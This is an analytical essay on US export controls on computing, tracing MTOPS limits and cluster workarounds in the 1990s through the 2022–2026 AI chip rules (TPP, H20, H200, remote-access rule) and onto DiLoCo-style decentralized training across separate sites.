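She also pointed out a less visible change, that from 20 March sellers would for the first time not have to notify the Commerce Department of exports below the licence level. These notices had let agencies object to a sale and require a licence application. Exporters filed more than 3,700 notices between February 1998 and September 2000, and objections turned 204 into licence applications. The government approved 39 of these with conditions. Of the other 165, it refused about 12 and returned the rest without a decision.

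Commerce and Defense officials thought the notices were of little use, since the government had blocked fewer than one in twenty of the proposed sales. GAO could not judge whether the blocked sales had mattered, partly because nobody had studied what such computers would do for the buyers. Each notice covered a single computer above a set speed, so it would not have revealed the institute's PCs. The change removed a check on single machines and, in Westin's view, left the government more dependent on sellers to know their customers.

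Senator Robert Bennett thought that technology had already overtaken the discussion. He read out a press release from Juno Online Services, an internet provider that planned to use its free subscribers' PCs for large calculations while the machines were idle. Juno claimed that its subscribers' computers, working together, would be the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett pointed out that someone in Iraq might use such a service without importing a computer. He supported GAO's call for a study but wanted it to be continuous, because a report finished in July would be obsolete by October.

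Juno's figure was hypothetical, and a network of home PCs would have suited only problems that divide into almost independent parts. But no limit on exported machines would have applied to computing power that a foreign customer used remotely.

### Studies and votes

Two other studies published in early 2001 agreed with GAO that the government should stop using MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, considered existing software controls a more reliable way to restrict technology transfer. *Computer Exports and National Security in a Global Era*, which CSIS published in April, argued that MTOPS, a fixed measure of one machine, could not describe clusters or computers linked over the internet, and that no other single measure could either. It recommended abandoning the computer controls altogether.

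CSIS based this partly on a broad definition of national security, which included a strong computer industry as well as good weapons. Bennett told the hearing that CSIS's president, former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, had once firmly opposed such exports but changed his mind because he feared that American manufacturers would lose foreign markets and the military would have to buy from foreign companies.

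Congress neither adopted the CSIS proposal nor tightened the controls. In September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for an export control bill that would have repealed the 1997 computer provisions and lifted controls on mass-market goods. During the debate, Senator Phil Gramm argued that there was little point in controlling something a terrorist could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. The House never finished work on its own version, and the bill did not become law.

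The House International Relations and Armed Services committees had each amended the House version, and the Armed Services text would have kept the 1997 provisions until the agencies devised a replacement. In May 2003 the House rejected a separate attempt at repeal by 217 votes to 207, according to a later edition of McLoughlin and Fergusson's briefing.

### From 190,000 MTOPS to a new formula

The Bush administration therefore kept a limit on single machines, and in January 2002 it announced that it would raise the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The reported reason was once again a commercial product, Intel's Itanium processor, and not an estimate of what clusters could do.

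A year later the administration stopped requiring licences for most sales of the chips themselves. Under the January 2003 rule, general-purpose microprocessors above 6,500 MTOPS needed a licence only for countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism, or for military customers and uses in countries such as China and Russia. Chip controls now depended mainly on the buyer and the intended use.

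Other governments had limited influence on these changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement set common control levels but left licensing to its members, and the European Union formally complained that Washington had relaxed its controls without consultation. Thompson said that allied officials called the United States hypocritical for demanding strict joint controls while loosening its own on computers. Governments cooperated more on replacing CTP. The United States and Japan jointly proposed a new formula, the Wassenaar members adopted it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put it into American law in April 2006.

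The new rating, adjusted peak performance, adds up the peak arithmetic speeds of all the processors in a computer, counting ordinary processors at 0.3 of their speed. But it kept the CTP formula's network exclusion almost unchanged. Exporters still add up only processors that share memory or work together through specially designed hardware, and leave out computers joined by an ordinary network or by software.

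For example, 512 ordinary processors with a peak of 5 billion FLOP/s each, in one parallel machine with specially designed links, would be rated at 512 × 5 billion × 0.3, or 768 billion weighted FLOP/s, just above the 2006 limit of 750 billion. If the same processors were in 256 two-processor servers on an Ethernet network, each server would be rated separately at 3 billion, far below the limit.

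### A sensible retreat or a lost control?

The argument that this was a sensible retreat depends on how easily a buyer could replace the machines that needed a licence. The Institute for Defense Analyses had estimated that, on suitable programs, a cluster could match a single machine rated at a quarter to a half of the cluster's combined rating. By that estimate, matching one 190,000 MTOPS server would take a combined rating of 380,000 to 760,000 MTOPS, or roughly 60 to 120 Itanium processors at 6,500 MTOPS each. Los Alamos had linked 140 computers in 1998 with four part-time staff. The estimate is rough, but a national laboratory could have managed even twice as many processors.

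By 2005 the controls also covered very little trade. That year the Commerce Department approved 13 licence applications for computers, worth $4.4 million, while computer exports totalled $46.5 billion. It refused no applications for tier 3 countries.

Thompson and others who saw a loss argued that the controls had never needed to be perfect. Loncaric (2001) wrote on the Beowulf list that they were meant to slow the spread of technology enough to keep a significant American lead, though he warned that obsolete rules could backfire. Thompson also thought that the controls cost industry little. GAO had found in 1998 that American exporters could name no tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign competitor, and Phillips put tier 3 at about five or six percent of American sales of fast computers a few years earlier. Industry replied that it feared for future sales, which those figures did not cover.

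The argument that raising the limit caused a loss is strongest for vector supercomputers and other machines with very fast access to memory. A full 16-processor Cray C90 rated about 21,000 MTOPS, so in 1996 no tier 3 customer could have bought one without a licence. By early 2001 the limit was about four times the C90's rating. A room of PCs could not replace such a machine for some codebreaking, yet the limit on vector machines rose with the limit on servers built from mass-market chips. A rule based on memory bandwidth might have distinguished the two kinds of machine. The 2006 formula partly did so by counting vector processors at 0.9 of their peak speed, three times the weight of ordinary ones, but it came five years after the limit was raised to 85,000 MTOPS.

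## Do today's AI chip export rules count linked chips?

The limits the United States has set on AI chips since October 2022 apply to each chip individually, although officials wrote them with linked chips in mind. Two other rules add chips together. One covers chips bound for a supercomputer in China, and the other, in force since 19 November 2026, covers foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

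An AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. To train a model, companies use thousands of these chips together to adjust its billions of internal values until it handles its training data well. The chips work on different parts of the calculation and keep exchanging results, like the nodes in a weather simulation, so slow links leave them idle.

### A limit on speed and links together

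The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, wrote the first limits. In its explanation of the rule, BIS (2022) argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its links to other chips could carry 600 billion bytes per second (600 GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions and leaving out the connections to memory.
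- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Like CTP, this rating gives more credit for operations on longer numbers and assumes that every part of the chip works at once. As in the 1990s, exporters had to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

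Only the condition on links dealt with aggregation. Manufacturers had told GAO in 2000 that governments could not control ordinary network switches. But makers of AI chips build the fast links into the chip itself, so officials could limit links without regulating network equipment. The limit was 600 GB/s, which is 48,000 times the rate of Fast Ethernet.

But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a designer could make a chip as fast as possible and still sell it freely in China as long as its links stayed below 600 GB/s.

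### The H800

In March 2023 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, announced the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip for Chinese customers. The H800 kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but Nvidia cut the speed of its links to other chips from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group, reports that Chinese firms could buy the H800 for nearly seven months. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model in less than two months. The H800's slower links made the work harder, and nobody outside the company can say how much faster it would have gone on H100s. But the slower links did not stop a capable team from training a leading model.

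### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test. It kept the product of a chip's processing speed and bit length, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H800 has a TPP of about 16,000, and the government told Nvidia to immediately stop selling it.

BIS also added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density limit was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers combine smaller chips to get similar performance. Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that manufacturers join inside one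 package.

Suppose a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 15,000 and an area of 750 square millimetres into four chips with a TPP of 3,750 each. All four would fall below a limit of 4,800, and a buyer could link them together again. But TPP and area shrink together, so each piece keeps the original chip's density of 20 and the density limit covers it. If the designer divides the chip into ten, each piece has a TPP of 1,500 and needs no licence, but the buyer has to link ten times as many parts.

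Sellers could ship chips in a lower band to China only after notifying the government. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just outside the band. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, and its density is about 2.9.

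Since links no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s. It also gave the chip very fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training). According to IFP, the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, although only the H100 needed a licence.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Licence for China under the October 2022 test | Licence for China under the October 2023 test |
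|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 16,000 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 16,000 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The 2022 version of the test discouraged Chinese buyers from joining fast chips over fast links, and the 2023 version stopped them from buying the fast chips. Neither version limited how many permitted chips a customer could buy and connect.

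### How many H20s make a supercomputer?

The October 2022 package also requires sellers to get a licence for a chip or computer if they know it will go into a supercomputer in China or help someone build, run or repair one. The rule now also covers Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5.

The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak performance of at least 100 PFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second. Racks 6.5 feet high covering a floor 80 feet square would fill that volume.

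This rule covers chips starting at 8 trillion operations a second or links of 150 GB/s, far below the limits in the chip test. It also adds up the peak speeds of all the chips in the system, and its definition doesn't exclude computers on an ordinary network. A Beowulf-style cluster in one room would count as a single system if it were fast enough.

The number of H20s that reach the limit is

200 PFLOP/s ÷ the 32-bit speed of one chip.

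IFP took the H20's speed as 74 trillion operations a second and got about 2,700 chips. That speed is for the TF32 format, in which the chip keeps only 19 of the 32 bits when it multiplies. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 does 44 trillion operations a second, which gives about 4,500 chips. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" performance, which normally means the ordinary format, so the higher count looks safer.

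Either number of chips fits easily into the space. IFP assumed eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack. It estimated that 2,700 H20s would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. With the same layout, 4,500 would need about 25,000 cubic feet.

The volume limit lets a company stay under the 200 PFLOP/s threshold by spreading out its chips. On the ordinary 32-bit reading, a company with 9,000 H20s could put 4,500 in each of two halls, far enough apart that no space of 41,600 cubic feet contained both, and connect the halls by optical fibre. Each hall would be just below the threshold.

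### The argument that Chinese companies had already passed the limit

In April 2025 IFP argued that the government should use this rule to stop a sale of H20s to three Chinese companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or some 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each. To keep every cluster below 2,700 chips, the companies would have had to build at least 494 of them, even though large clusters are more efficient. With a limit of 4,500 chips, they would still have needed nearly 300.

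IFP also claimed that Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. IFP calculated that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months, depending on how much of their peak speed they achieved. It thought so long a run unlikely because DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months.

The case against Tencent is weaker than the argument about the order. The evidence that Tencent used H20s came from a software repository whose instructions covered only fine-tuning, the shorter stage of adjusting a model after its main training. IFP also cited an independent analysis. The estimated training time also depends on the 2,700 figure. With 4,500 H20s, the same calculation gives roughly two to five months, which is not implausible for a training run, so Tencent could have stayed below the limit on that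 reading.

IFP's claim that DeepSeek's cluster also broke the rule has the same problem. The H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If the H800 matched it, 2,048 of them would reach about 137 PFLOP/s, well short of the 200 PFLOP/s threshold. In the TF32 format, they would exceed 1,000 PFLOP/s.

The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April that H20 exports to China would need a licence, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing on 15 April, shortly after IFP's piece appeared. IFP then added a note that the government considered H20 exports a violation of the supercomputer rule. That claim went further than Nvidia's filing. The licence requirement reflected the same concern as IFP's argument about the order, but it was not a finding that Tencent or DeepSeek had broken the law.

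The United States cleared the H20 for sale again around the middle of 2025, but the Chinese government then objected. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July over alleged hidden access points in the chip.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The Chinese electronics company Huawei has shown how far strong links can make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips through optical links so that they work almost as one machine. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 much faster Nvidia chips.

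| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit arithmetic | about 300 PFLOP/s | about 180 PFLOP/s |
| Fast memory | about 49 trillion bytes | about 14 trillion bytes |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | about 1,230 trillion bytes | about 580 trillion bytes |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but the whole system's peak speed is about 1.7 times that of the Nvidia rack. The Huawei system has more than three times the memory, fills 16 racks, and draws nearly four times the power, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. These speeds are theoretical, like MTOPS ratings.

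CloudMatrix is only a partial parallel to the 1990s Beowulf clusters, whose parts each fell below the licence level. A single 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, more than twice the American limit, so an American company would have needed a licence to sell an equivalent chip to China. Huawei could build the system because it had obtained the components for such chips, not because the rules left out linked chips.

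Much of the silicon came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to IFP, Huawei violated American rules by using shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. Huawei also stockpiled at least a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, after planned controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024. IFP estimated in 2025 that these stocks were enough to make about a million 910Cs. That would supply some 2,600 CloudMatrix systems, after which Huawei would depend on what Chinese factories could make.

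### The H200 policy of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS published the formal change in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's memory bandwidth is about 4,800 GB/s.

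The limit on memory bandwidth closed part of the gap that the H20 had exposed. It also resembles the memory bandwidth option in GAO's 2000 report. The new policy requires applicants to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth but does not restore the limit on it.

The policy does limit quantity. For each product, the combined TPP of the chips sold to China and Macau may not exceed half the total sold to customers in the United States. None of the 1990s thresholds had a similar limit. Applicants also have to show that the sales will not delay American orders, have an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips, and list customers in China, Russia and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

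BIS approved far more chips than reached Chinese data centres. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gave a limit of 75,000 chips per approved company, while Tom's Hardware understood the limit to be 100,000. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German-language news summary, put the total approved by 11 May at 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of those requested.

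Beijing then held most of them back. Its planning agency approved each purchase separately, and ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each. If either company installed its 10,000 chips in one hall, the chips would reach about 670 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, more than three times the supercomputer threshold.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that sales of those products to Chinese customers had totaled $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, and that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The case-by-case policy remained in place, but by December it had little effect on what Chinese companies could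 obtain.

### Counting chips that customers rent

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them. The October 2023 rules required a licence for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but they did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that bought chips and rented out computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to China. In 2001, Senator Bennett had warned of this kind of remote use.

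The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for these chips, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule and replaced it with a narrower one. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

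Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole, including over digital links. This is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

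This is almost the opposite of the network exclusion in the CTP formula. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s at a data centre in Malaysia and 500 at another in Thailand. Each site supplies about 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the sites run separately. If their owner runs them as one linked system, they supply about 16 million TPP and need a licence.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts to serve such a customer above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get one. Services that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

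The rule covers only chips that exceed the limits for a single chip. A data centre in Malaysia could install 10,000 H20s and rent them to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP would be about 24 million, twice the threshold, but the rule does not cover the H20. The supercomputer rule would not apply either, because the machine would not be in China. An operator could also divide a customer's work between sites that it does not formally link, and the exporter would have to know enough about the data centre's business to notice.

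The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now says that supplying this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that the agency once thought it lacked that authority.

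The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. By December 2026, an American seller needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, to these five countries, or to any data centre that rented enough computing power to Chinese companies.

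### Lewis's comparison with MTOPS

James Lewis argues in *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over sales of the chip, that the United States is repeating the failure of the MTOPS controls. In the 1990s, he writes, buyers could get around the threshold by combining weaker chips that needed no licence, steady progress in chips forced officials to keep raising the threshold, and the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects today's controls to have the same result and concludes that the United States would do better to win the Chinese market than to close it.

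His point about combining weaker chips has some support. DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, and Chinese companies had acquired about a million H20s before they placed the $16 billion order. But the supply of these chips was easier to cut off than the supply of PCs, because the H800 and H20 came from one American company, while many firms made PCs, including Chinese ones. The government ended H800 sales with a notice to Nvidia and stopped 1.3 million H20s the same way, but no single notice could have stopped sales of the Pentium III.

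Chips have gotten past the current controls mostly where officials were slow or enforcement was weak. Nvidia sold the H800 legally because of how BIS wrote the 2022 test, and Huawei obtained its dies through shell companies. Governments can fix such mistakes, at least in principle, whereas by 2000 they could no longer stop people from clustering ordinary PCs.

Lewis's argument is stronger on progress in chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the limit of 4,800, so after October 2023 Nvidia had to sell a slightly slower version in China. The MTOPS limits began to fail in the same way, as ordinary products caught up with them. The H200 policy is different. BIS justified the change by the need to preserve American leadership in AI, not by claiming that H200s had become impossible to control, and it could have gone on refusing licences.

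Specialists complained in 2000 that MTOPS ignored how quickly a processor could get data from memory. TPP has the same defect, which Lewis does not mention. This is why an H20 could be faster than an H100 at inference with about a seventh of the TPP.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to replace than any part of a 1990s cluster. Those clusters used mass-market PC memory, but AI chips need HBM, and IFP reported in 2025 that Chinese companies could not yet make it at scale. The controls on HBM at first covered only memory sold separately, so China still got the HBM contained in every H20 that reached it.

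DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model but could get 16,000, according to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. He put Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, which all Chinese AI companies had to share. If the transcript is genuine, Chinese companies know how to combine weaker chips but cannot get enough of them.

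Cost now excludes more buyers than it did when Avalon was built. The enlarged Avalon cluster cost $313,082, which a university department might have raised. At $12,000 each, the 4,500 H20s needed to reach the supercomputer level would cost $54 million, before servers, networks or a building. Few research institutes could afford that, but ByteDance and Tencent can, and the US government is trying to slow down companies like them.

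Combining weaker chips also takes more electricity. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 chips would make about 42 CloudMatrix systems drawing about 23 megawatts, while Nvidia racks with the same peak speed would draw about 10. The extra electricity adds to the cost, but a government that wants the computing power can decide to pay for it.

It is too early to judge whether the controls will strengthen the Chinese chip industry, as Lewis predicts. China has been investing in it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips increasingly do inference while Nvidia's still do most of the training. But the events of 2026 count against his remedy, because they suggest that the United States may no longer be able to win the Chinese market by relaxing its own rules. When Washington offered to sell the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The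 Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

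## How far can AI training be spread over separate sites?

Groups of chips at separate sites can train one language model over the internet. By March 2026, independent participants had trained a model of about 72 billion parameters this way, using roughly a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models of 2025. A company can go much further by connecting its own data centres with dedicated optical fibre, which such participants do not have.

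### Copies that must agree after every step

A model's parameters are the values that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to move each parameter so that the model predicts that text a little better.

Developers use data parallelism to save time. At each training step, several groups of chips, each with a full copy of the model, process different parts of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and each makes the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical. Without this averaging, the copies would drift apart, and each would learn from only part of the data.

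The weather programs that ran well on Beowulf clusters exchanged only the values at the edges of each block. Data parallelism needs far more communication because the gradient has one entry for every parameter, so each exchange is as large as the model.

For a model with 72.7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full exchange is about 145 GB. A link of 100 Mbit/s, the speed of Avalon's Fast Ethernet, carries 12.5 million bytes per second, so the exchange takes

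145 billion bytes ÷ 12.5 million bytes per second ≈ 11,600 seconds, or about 3.2 hours.

In a run of 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 37 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) similarly estimates that the exchanges for DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

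Data centres avoid the problem with much faster links. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second and links inside a server carry hundreds. Even in a data centre, one slow or broken chip holds up all the others, because no group of chips can start the next step until every group has finished the previous one. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s.

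### Sending less

Most entries in a gradient are small, so a group of chips can send just the largest ones and lose fairly little. Compressing the 145 GB exchange by a factor of 146 would cut it to 1 GB, which would take about 80 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s.

The factor comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the 72-billion-parameter model was trained. The training software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 4 bytes per value, the whole block would need 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Compared with 2-byte values, the reduction is only 73-fold. The compressed update is therefore about 2 GB, and sending it takes about 160 seconds instead of 80.

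The software stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update. Small changes in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

But compression alone is not enough. In that run each step took about 40 seconds, so a 160-second exchange after every step would have left the chips working only a fifth of the time. If the groups exchange updates every 30 steps, they compute for 20 minutes between exchanges, and the chips work about 88 percent of the time. Beowulf programmers got a similar gain from larger grids, which gave each node more computing to do for every message.

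### Local steps and DiLoCo

Training methods in which copies work alone for a while and then combine their results go back to the 1990s. The best known is local SGD, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of moving parameters along the gradient one batch at a time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for distributed low-communication training, and it works in rounds:

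1. Every group of chips starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is the total distance its copy has moved.
4. The groups average their differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared starting model, and every group copies the result and begins again.

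Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The simplest form of local SGD averages the two copies, which gives 0.85. DiLoCo instead averages the differences from the starting value, 0.10 and 0.20, and treats the result, 0.15, as if it were a gradient. It then applies momentum, so the shared model also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This produced much better models than plain averaging.

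Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups trained this way matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though these first tests used small models. The match is perhaps surprising, since a weather forecast computed from border values hundreds of steps old would be badly wrong. But a weather program has one correct answer for each cell, while a language model can reach similar quality with many different sets of parameters, so copies that drift apart a little can still be combined.

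Nobody has a full theory of why DiLoCo works. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function. Confidence that DiLoCo works at a given model size therefore has to come from experiments at or near that size.

### Streaming and decoupled versions

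DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data, but the groups still send it all at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the groups divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different steps. With 24 fragments and a round of 24 steps, groups training a 72.7-billion-parameter model would exchange about 6 GB at every step instead of 145 GB every 24 steps. The total is the same, but the load on the link is steady. The groups also keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short.

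Both methods still need all the groups to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group, called a learner, trains at its own speed without waiting for the others. A central program on ordinary processors, the syncer, collects a fragment of the model from the learners that are ready, averages it and sends back the updated version. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the average. If one learner breaks down, the syncer leaves it out and the others carry on.

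How long the syncer waits greatly affects both the system's efficiency and the model's quality. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two kinds of Google chip, and the slowest learner was 18 percent behind the fastest even before they added more variation. When the syncer waited for all eight, the system did useful work only 84 percent of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one learner reported, the system lost no time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short extra wait while the learners were computing anyway kept the system fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

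With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo also matched ordinary data-parallel training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The real experiments used roughly a thousand chips, and the results for very large systems are simulated. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. In the simulation, eight learners spent 88 percent of their time on useful steps, compared with 58 percent for data-parallel training that could drop broken chips.

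Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. These links are 20 to 50 times as fast as in the 100 Mbit/s example, but data centres can get that speed from existing internet connections.

### What more copies cost

Charles and colleagues measured how much quality DiLoCo loses as the number of copies grows. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and tuned the settings separately for each combination of model size and number of copies. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. They compared each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, with the loss from ordinary data-parallel training.

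| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More copies always increased the loss, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. The researchers used this pattern to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters without further tuning. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training at both sizes. Four copies did slightly worse, by 0.18 percent at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent at 10 billion, so the gap did not keep shrinking. The researchers did not report results for eight copies at these sizes.

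Differences of one or two percent look trivial, but loss falls very slowly as developers spend more on training, so a small increase in loss can cancel a large amount of computing. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results makes it possible to estimate how much:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116),

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. To get back to the original loss, a developer needs a model about 1.28 times as large. The study used 20 tokens of training text (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, so a larger model also gets more text, and the computing grows with the square of its size. The cost of eight copies is therefore about 1.28² ≈ 1.6 times as much computing.

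Epoch AI estimated 1.5 times from the same study. It then extended the trend to 10,000 participants and estimated about 6 times the computing of a centralised run, while the fitted formula gives nearly 9 times. Both figures extrapolate more than a thousandfold from measurements of at most eight copies. The formula also applies the same penalty at every model size, although the measured penalty shrank as models grew, so it may overstate the extra computing needed for a very large model.

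Longer gaps between exchanges also increased the loss, but less so for larger models. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth sites would need to keep chips busy half the time while training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3. Data-parallel training needed about 127 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 2 Gbit/s. The simulation covered only whether the data would arrive in time, not how good the model would be, and no one had trained a model of that size with DiLoCo.

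### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes as the first globally trained language model at the scale of 10 billion parameters. Up to 14 approved participants on several continents each contributed a server with eight H100s, for a maximum of 112 chips. Using the DiLoCo method, each server trained alone for 100 steps, then exchanged an update with the others, with each value rounded to 8 bits. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8 minutes of exchanging, so the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

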